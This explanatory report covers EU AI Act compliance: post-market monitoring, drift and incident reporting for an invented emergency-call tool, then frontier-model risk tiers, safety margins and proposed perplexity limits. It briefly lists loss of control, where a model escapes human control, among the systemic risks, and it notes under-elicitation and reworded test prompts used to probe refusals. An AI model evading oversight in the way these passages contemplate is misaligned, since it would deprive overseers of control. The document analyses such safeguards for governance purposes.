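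After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the Commission's draft guidance applies this rule when the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

Article 26 does not expressly require the service to find out which callers' patients had a cardiac arrest and send the company the results. But the draft standard requires a provider that cannot detect failures without the deployer to put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use, if they are necessary to reduce risk. The service, as deployer, has to follow those instructions, so the company could write: "By the tenth of each month, the service reports how many arrests its crews confirmed and how many of those the tool flagged." The company should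 also ask the service to keep logs for more than six months, because its objective covers a calendar year.

### Deciding what counts as a breach

The draft requires procedures that define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of a quality objective. It names single events, a collection of events over a period, deviations and shifts over time, and tolerances within which exceeding a threshold is acceptable. For the emergency-call tool, the definitions could look like this:

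| Kind of breach | Example |
|---|---|
| Single event | The tool stops processing calls for more than ten minutes |
| Several events in a period | It misses 19 or more arrests in a month |
| Drift over time | Misses over the past twelve months reach 184 |
| Outside a tolerance range | It raises fewer than 200 or more than 295 false flags in a month |

The range for false flags is based on how much the monthly count varies by chance. The centre expects about 248, and chance alone will seldom move the count by more than 47 in either direction.

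A provider can use a tolerance to lower an objective without admitting it. If it sets an objective of 80% but tolerates 77% indefinitely, its real objective is 77%. A tolerance is safer with a time limit, such as one month of missing the objective before an investigation begins.

### Why performance changes

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, and it can happen even if the software stays the same. A different mix of callers may be enough to cause it. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) followed a sepsis warning model at 24 American hospitals during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, which made the model a very different tool for staff to use. The study counted alerts rather than errors, so it doesn't show how much accuracy suffered.

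A system's users can also change after its release. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the fall.

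A similar loss of skill among dispatchers would hurt patients without changing the tool's sensitivity. If dispatchers recognised only half of the arrests the tool missed, instead of two-thirds, the same 150 misses would lead to 7.5 deaths a year, above the company's criterion of seven. The company therefore has to monitor both the tool's flags and what dispatchers do when there is no flag.

Feedback loops arise when a system's outputs alter the data that later versions learn from. If a model flags a patient as at risk and treatment then saves them, their record may look like that of someone who was never in danger. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions. In the simulation, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one or two rounds of retraining on data altered by its own use. The size of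 the effect depends on how well staff act on the predictions. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible.

An AI system's performance can also change when a supplier updates the model it is built on. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared how two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, answered the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Those models are now obsolete and the task is artificial, but a product built on them could have changed just as abruptly without its provider editing any code.

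Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models explicitly to this paragraph and made breaches punishable by fines. The paragraph does not specifically mention notice of updates, so the company should write into the contract a requirement for such notice and a right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

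Performance does not always drift after release. The Swedish trial of a tool for ranking waiting patients found no systematic fall in performance between 2021 and 2024, although the researchers updated their model twice.

### A control chart for missed arrests

A control chart plots a count month by month against the variation that chance would produce. Walter Shewhart devised it for factories in the 1920s. The dispatch centre handles about 83 cardiac arrests a month, and the tool normally misses 15%:

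> expected misses = 83 × 0.15 ≈ 12.5
>
> standard deviation = √(83 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 3.25

Shewhart's usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected number of misses. Here the limit is 22.2, so the chart raises an alarm at 23 misses. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs in about 0.2% of months, or about once in 40 years.

If sensitivity falls to 75%, the tool will miss about 21 arrests in an average month, which is still below the limit. The chance of an alarm is then 32% each month, so detection takes 3.1 months on average, with about a one in ten chance of taking longer than six. The tool misses roughly eight extra arrests each month, for an average of 26 by the time the alarm occurs. On the earlier assumption that 30 misses lead to one death, the delay causes nearly one death on average.

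The company can tighten the alarm:

| Alarm at | False alarms, on average | Chance of detecting the fall each month | Average delay | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 misses | One in 40 years | 32% | 3.1 months | 26 |
| 21 misses | One in 8.5 years | 52% | 1.9 months | 16 |
| 19 misses | One in 27 months | 71% | 1.4 months | 12 |
| 17 misses | One in 9 months | 86% | 1.2 months | 10 |

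A limit of 19 is a better choice than 23 or 17. Lowering it from 23 to 19 avoids 14 misses, or about half a death, each time sensitivity really falls this far. A false alarm takes engineers some days of listening to missed calls and finding nothing wrong. If such a fall happens once in five years, the company would investigate about two false alarms for each real one, which seems a reasonable amount of work. Lowering the limit to 17 avoids only two more misses and triples the false alarms to about one every nine months, and engineers who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

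The monthly chart is poor at detecting smaller falls in sensitivity. If sensitivity slips from 85% to 80%, an alarm set at 23 misses a month would take about 18 months to go off, on average. The company should therefore also add up the misses from the past twelve months. With 1,000 arrests and 85% sensitivity, it should expect 150 misses, and the limit, three standard deviations above that, is 184. A tool that had performed at 80% all year would have about a 90% chance of reaching that limit.

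The limits also have to change with the number of arrests. In a cold month with 110 arrests, the usual limit would rise from 23 misses to 28. A very low count also deserves attention, because a month with only two misses is much more likely to mean that the service has stopped reporting some outcomes than that the tool has suddenly improved.

Pooling data from several dispatch centres shortens the delay. With ten centres of this size, a fall to 75% across all of them would almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first month. But a fall at one centre would add only eight misses to a normal total of 125, too few to distinguish from random variation, so each centre still needs its own chart. For non-native speakers, who report about eight arrests a month at this centre, a monthly chart would be nearly useless, and the company has to rely on pooled or yearly figures.

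### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The chart depends on the company learning promptly which calls concerned a cardiac arrest. If the crews' findings arrive two months late, detecting the fall to 75% with the alarm at 23 takes about five months, with over 40 extra misses in that time.

Outcomes that the company never receives are worse, because they can make the tool look better than it is. The service will probably check every flagged call, since the flag is on the record, but it may overlook an arrest that nobody recognised at the time. Suppose the tool flags 750 arrests and misses 250, and the service identifies only three-quarters of the misses. The company would then count 750 flagged arrests and about 188 misses, and calculate a sensitivity of 80%. The tool would appear to meet its 80% objective, although its true sensitivity is 75%.

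Only one in 641 unflagged calls concerns an arrest, so listening to a random sample of a thousand would turn up one or two. The company would do better to search ambulance records for resuscitation attempts and match them to calls, or to review calls that scored just below the threshold. Reviewing only those calls would miss the arrests that score close to zero.

The company can get indirect signals sooner by tracking the distribution of scores, the share of words the speech recognition transcribes with low confidence, the proportion of calls through an interpreter, and how often dispatchers dismiss flags. These signals can reveal a likely cause within days, but they do not measure harm. The number of flags is a weak signal by itself. If sensitivity fell to 75% and false flags stayed the same, the monthly total would drop from about 318 to 310, too small a change to notice.

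So the company should follow an unusual signal with a quick test on stored recordings with known outcomes. If the speech recognition has changed, the company can run the new version on recordings of 400 old arrests in an afternoon instead of waiting for the chart. This works only for changes in the software, because old recordings can't show how the system performs with new callers.

### Following a breach through

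Suppose the company's speech-recognition supplier installs a new version on 1 March without notice, and the new version recognises older people's speech poorly. The tool misses 21 arrests that month, which is above the alarm limit of 19. The company receives the figures on 10 April.

This is a nonconformity, the draft standard's term for a requirement the provider has failed to meet. The company must control the problem, deal with its consequences, and determine how serious and widespread it is. Here it restores the old speech model and checks every other centre that received the update. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and tell its deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also inform the authority.

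Restoring the old model is a correction, whereas the draft uses "corrective action" to mean removing the cause so that the problem does not come back. The supplier's bad update is only part of the cause. The contract allowed updates without notice, and the company's process did not stop an untested model from reaching live calls. The company must fix both the contract and the process, and later check that the fixes worked.

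On 12 April, the ambulance service reports that a patient died after a call on 3 April that the tool had not flagged. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. The definition, as quoted by the European Commission (2025) in its draft guidance, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a death. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, are:

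| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other, such as serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |

The draft standard mentions only critical infrastructure for the two-day limit, so a provider that relied on the draft alone could report a widespread infringement too late. (The term refers broadly to breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states.)

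The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the ambulance service connected the death with the missing flag on 5 April, the company should assume that its ten days end on 15 April, three days after it first hears of the death. The Act allows an incomplete first report, and the company will need that option. Until it has told the authority, the company must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before restoring the old one. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

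It is less clear which deaths the company must report. Even at its normal sensitivity, the tool misses 150 arrests a year, and dispatchers also fail to recognise about 50 of these. Most of those 50 patients will die, but on the company's assumptions only one in ten would have survived if the tool had flagged the arrest, and nobody can tell which ones. The Act does not specify whether a 10% chance is a "reasonable likelihood", or whether a miss within the declared error rate is an incident. Reporting every such death would mean about one report a week, but if the company reported none, authorities would not learn of the tool's most serious harm. Before release, the company should ask its authority which of these deaths to report and record the answer.

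The final guidance may help, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in summer 2026 that the Commission had not yet published it. Several member states had not appointed all of their authorities either. Providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose model mostly report to the Commission's AI Office instead, under a paragraph that the July 2026 amendment added. The reporting duty is narrower where other EU law already requires equivalent reports, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. If the tool were also a medical device, for example, only breaches of fundamental rights would need a report under Article 73.

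The draft standard requires the provider to review its quality management system, including the objectives, at planned intervals. The provider must hold an extra review when the investigation of a serious incident shows that the quality management system is inadequate. The investigation shows that in this case, because the company had no control over its supplier's updates. Top management might add the objective "No supplier's model processes live calls until it has passed our release test."

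### When a provider may lower an objective

If the tool ends the year at 78%, the company may want to lower its objective to 75%, but missing a target is not evidence that a lower one is appropriate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The draft standard requires the company to review its objectives and does not expressly forbid lowering one. The draft risk management standard from CEN-CENELEC also includes a process for updating risk acceptability criteria.

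New evidence about harm is a better reason to change an objective. Suppose the company learns that dispatchers recognise 80% of missed arrests unaided, instead of two-thirds. It would then take 50 misses to cause one death, so the company's criterion of seven deaths per 1,000 arrests would allow 350 misses, or a sensitivity of 65%. The company could still hardly adopt 65%, because the tool has already achieved 85% and Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risk as far as technically feasible.

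Lowering the objective is easiest to defend when it reduces total harm. If needless ambulance trips kill more people than the company assumed, raising the score needed to flag a call could save lives overall, even though the system would catch fewer cardiac arrests. The company would have to show this with data and check that no single group of callers bears the loss.

Whatever the reason, the company should revise the risk assessment before it revises the objective. The new objective should apply only to future years, so that the 78% result stays on record as a failure. If the tool's expected accuracy has changed, the company must also correct the figures in the instructions for use, because the ambulance service bought the tool believing that it would catch 85% of arrests.

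### When a change makes a new system

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act treats the modified system as new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the concept to EU product law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, the question is whether a change goes beyond the original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. Under the same guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

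Applied to the emergency-call tool, the definition would probably give these results:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Engineers fix a spelling mistake on the screen | No |
| The company retrains the tool as planned, and performance stays within the planned limits | No |
| An unplanned new speech model lowers sensitivity for older callers | Yes |
| The company extends the tool from Dutch to German calls without having planned this | Yes |
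| Callers' accents change but the software does not | No |

In the last case, the tool may no longer comply with the law even though no one has modified it. The company doesn't need a new conformity assessment, but it still has to restore compliance.

An ambulance service can also make a substantial modification, for example by reprogramming the tool to flag strokes. It then becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the provider's duties. The original company must cooperate with the service. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this includes handing over technical documentation and warning of known failures. The company is exempt if it clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one, but that exception makes little sense for a tool that was high-risk from the start. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original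 one about the change.

Schnurr also gives an example that the definition of substantial modification covers poorly. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second system that uses those estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. A planned update improves the estimates, but the ward system then receives inputs outside the range its provider tested. Its performance can degrade although nobody changed it, and neither provider has made a substantial modification. Monitoring interactions under Article 72 is the only obvious safeguard, and it depends on each provider knowing about the other system.

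Small updates pose a similar problem. If each new version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five updates can lower the tool's sensitivity from 85% to 80%. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems, but suggests a periodic check on whether small changes have together become substantial. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, although the periodic check would give them more work. The check is worth the modest extra work, and providers can build it in by comparing every version with the one that passed the original assessment. Guidelines on substantial modification are in preparation, according to a Commission list on IPEX, an information exchange between parliaments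 in the EU.

### Changes planned in advance

Because the definition covers only unplanned changes, a provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. A description such as "The tool will learn from new calls" would not be enough, because it doesn't limit how the tool may change.

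The United States has used a similar approach for medical devices since Congress authorised it in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

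The draft of EN 18286 suggests much the same contents. The documentation can describe the planned changes and the performance expected from them, a step-by-step procedure with test methods and numerical limits, and an impact assessment that covers the quality objectives and the cumulative effect of all changes. The documentation is also meant to explain how to identify each version, so that an inspector does not compare the software with the wrong file.

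For the emergency-call tool, a plan could read:

> The company may retrain the tool on new Dutch-language calls up to twice a year. It releases a new version only if that version flags at least 334 of 400 arrests that neither the developers nor the tool had seen, wrongly flags no more than 3.5% of other calls, and is no less sensitive for non-native speakers than the version first assessed.

Twice a year is about as often as this centre could supply 400 new arrests. Quarterly retraining would need recordings from elsewhere.

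A tool that learned every night would be much harder to control, because the centre has fewer than three arrests a day, too few to test each night's version. The company could let the tool learn in the background and release the result only after the twice-yearly test. It could also restrict what the tool may adjust, for example by testing the flagging score at 0.55 and 0.6 and then letting it move only between those values. In either case, an alarm on the control chart should stop the learning and restore the last version that passed the test.

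The main difference from the American system is who examines the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, a notified body would do this for many medical devices, but the emergency-call company assesses its own conformity and so approves its own plan. If the plan's limits are too loose, an authority may notice only when it asks for the file, possibly after several versions have handled live calls.

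## Risk thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models

If the emergency-call company builds its call summaries on a language model rented from a large AI developer, the company must still make its own product comply with the AI Act, but the developer follows different rules, in Chapter V. For the most capable models, these rules address harms such as a biological attack or a model that escapes human control. The company can count missed cardiac arrests, but nobody has a yearly count of such catastrophes. Developers therefore mostly set thresholds for what a model is able to do, and add safeguards when a model reaches one.

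### Which models the rules cover

Article 51 applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is specific to these capabilities, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the EU market through either the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

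The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or fragments of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

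A compute threshold works well for deciding who has to follow the rules, because developers can calculate the figure before training starts and an authority can check it without testing the model. But the threshold is a poor guide to safety. The two models above would be about equally dangerous. If a developer removed every virology paper from the training data, the model might become much less useful to a terrorist, while the number of operations would hardly change.

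The threshold also becomes outdated as less advanced models pass it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. They suggest raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding thresholds based on capabilities.

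Under Article 55, the provider of a covered model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is generally the same as for providers of high-risk systems. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

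### What following the Code proves

No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signatories do not gain a presumption of conformity by following the Code, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says they do. Under the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and Article 55(2) attaches the presumption to harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore find a provider's risks unacceptable even if the provider had followed every measure.

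### From a risk to an estimate

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The signatory must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

The signatory must always assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types that correspond to the Act's list of harms.

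Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, but they hardly feature in the four specified risks. This compromise settled a dispute during the drafting between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal concern for matters such as large-scale discrimination. As a result, a provider must always set a threshold for biological weapons, but must set one for discrimination only if its own review finds a systemic risk of it.

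For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios of how harm could occur and tests the model. The tests can include "human uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The signatory then estimates the "probability and severity of harm". It can express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

### Systemic risk tiers

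A systemic risk tier is a defined level of risk from a general-purpose model, which the provider uses to decide whether it may develop or release the model. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may also incorporate the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other metrics. The provider must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four that the Code specifies, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

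An invented developer could measure biological risk with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in growing a pathogen. Novices complete 10% of the tasks without the model. The developer sets two tiers:

| Tier | Novices using the model complete | Condition for accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% of the tasks | Filters block dangerous requests |
| 2 | 60% of the tasks | Only vetted laboratories get access, and security can stop a well-funded thief |

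The company cannot release the emergency-call tool if it falls short of its acceptance limit. If this model reaches Tier 2, however, the developer can still release it once the stronger safeguards are in place and the developer can justify why they make the risk acceptable. In the Framework, the developer must describe those safeguards in advance and justify why the tiers and other criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

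The signatory must include a "safety margin" when it applies its criteria. The margin must account for possible changes in the risk, weaknesses in the assessment and the chance that safeguards fail. One weakness the Code names is "under-elicitation", where testers fail to bring out everything a model can do.

Suppose novices complete 52% of the tasks with the new model. The developer's earlier tests understated what its models could later do by up to six percentage points, and it expects better software tools to add five more after release. Adding this 11-point margin gives 63%, so the developer should treat the model as Tier 2. Testing more novices would not remove the need for the margin, because it would not reveal an ability that the testers never thought to bring out. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

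### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement therefore covers models that the developer uses only internally, and even further training. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the full assessment before proceeding.

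The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The signatory must also define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should stop, such as criminals or disloyal employees. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Before a model is released, the AI Office receives a report with a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of what the model did as well as its score.

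Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that in 2026 a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. A combined forecast could show a company that its safeguards will be late, but companies that share staff, methods and optimism may all be wrong in the same direction.

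CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, which keeps them from adjusting it just before a release. This protection is limited because a signatory may update its Framework at any time, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office access. Our invented developer could move Tier 2 from 60% to 70% a month before a launch, though it could not do so secretly and would have to justify the new number.

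Someone inside the company also has to decide whether a model has reached a tier. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the part of the Code that divides this work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under that division, someone other than the manager who owns the biological risk would also check whether the testers' 52% figure is correct.

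### Compute, capability and risk

The Code uses tiers based on capabilities, but a developer could instead set a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two approaches.

| Threshold | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability | What the model can do | Novices complete 60% of the laboratory tasks |
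| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | 25 expected deaths a year |

Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what people care about. A developer can compare a model's estimated risk with that of a chemical plant, and good safeguards lower the estimate. The threshold can also stay the same when technology changes. Capability thresholds leave out many factors outside the model that affect risk, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how quickly a health service would notice an outbreak.

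The trouble is the calculation. Suppose that five groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, that the model gives each group a 2% chance of getting the help it lacks, and that 1% of attacks then succeed and kill 10,000 people:

> 5 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

Each of the first three numbers is a guess. If each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.4 to 270 deaths. A threshold of 25 deaths falls within that range, so the developer cannot tell whether it has met the threshold.

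Past experience offers little help in estimating the chance of such an attack. If none had occurred in twenty years, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 14% a year. Even this assumes that conditions stayed the same, and a new model that makes attacks easier changes them.

Koessler and colleagues accept that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In the example, expected deaths equal 500 times the chance that the model supplies the missing help, so a limit of 25 deaths allows a 5% chance. The developer would place its tier at the test score it believes corresponds to that chance.

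This does not make the uncertainty go away, since the link between a laboratory score and a real attack is another guess. But picking 60% without any calculation also implies an assumption about deaths, and a written estimate at least lets a biologist point out which part is bad. The Code's approach is similar, because signatories must estimate probability and severity but define their tiers by capabilities. (Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it.)

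Besides benchmark validity, capability thresholds face the problem that some capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the independent evaluator METR, reports this for capabilities relevant to AI research. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A tier defined as "as good as an expert" is of little use once most new models pass it.

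A model's capabilities also differ from its actual behaviour. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks and reserving the most expensive safety tests for some models. It says the available safety benchmarks are still in development. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an early attempt to make such results understandable to outsiders. It grades models on the Code's four specified risks, using existing benchmark questions, reworded versions with the same intent, and more elaborate tasks for AI agents. Rewording the questions is a sensible way to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests only in their familiar wording. But a grade of C on cyber offence does not establish whether a developer may release the model, because that also depends on the model's safeguards and on who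 can use it.

### One danger, three wordings

At least 12 companies had published frameworks for their most capable models by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR (2025) offers companies an example framework based mainly on the Code, with blanks to fill in.

The frameworks resemble each other in structure but differ in what they measure. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all had a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons. Companies revise these documents often, so the table shows the 2025 wording in paraphrase and not necessarily the current rules:

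| Company | Who receives help | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create a known threat |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

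A model that could guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent but gave no useful advice on releasing it would probably reach OpenAI's threshold. It might stay below Anthropic's, which included deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a risk threshold, because the company had to consider how much harm would follow.

None of the three definitions contains a number. "Meaningful", "significant" and "severe" become measurable only through the tests used to apply them, and two companies could use the same words but require very different scores. Comparing the companies therefore requires comparing their tests.

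Companies also have to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although it had not established that it had. A safety margin should work this way, since waiting for proof would have meant releasing a possibly dangerous model with the weaker safeguards.

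### When expectation is enough

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. A rapid acceleration could leave people too little time to test and control new models. The threshold is met if the company either observes such an acceleration or expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

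The Code requires signatories to act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, and to forecast when they will reach the next tier. If a company waited until it observed the acceleration, several more powerful models might arrive before its safeguards were ready.

However, a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than a test result. Five days before the filing, METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that disclosure could speed up competitors. The public can therefore read METR's independent conclusion but cannot examine much of the reasoning behind it.

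An early declaration does little harm if it only brings safeguards forward. The greater danger is that a company forecasts it will stay below a threshold and postpones its safeguards. A framework that accepts a forecast as a reason to apply safeguards should require stronger evidence for postponing them.

### Could labs agree on a limit to perplexity?

Each company's tiers apply only to its own models, and a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that all developers should share limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate enough safeguards before passing each limit.

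The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average surprise over a text of *n* tokens:

> loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(token | all earlier tokens)
>
> perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

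Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for measuring perplexity, which tracks general progress that may bring dangers nobody has thought of. A test for biological weapons can reveal only the danger it was designed for. Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

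Models could reach such a limit quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI's test text is small, as thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so the trend is uncertain.

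Different developers' numbers are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. If the limit were 0.76 per token, only the second model would appear to have crossed it.

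Dividing by the number of characters would fix this problem, but the developers would still need to measure the same text, and each now uses its own private code. An independent body would have to keep the shared text secret, because a published text could leak into the training data. Altman and Brockman do not name anyone to check compliance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that they do not specify the first limit or what would happen to a company that broke it.

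Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan publishes Anthropic's loss figures and offers to work on shared measures, but objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them as the same model.

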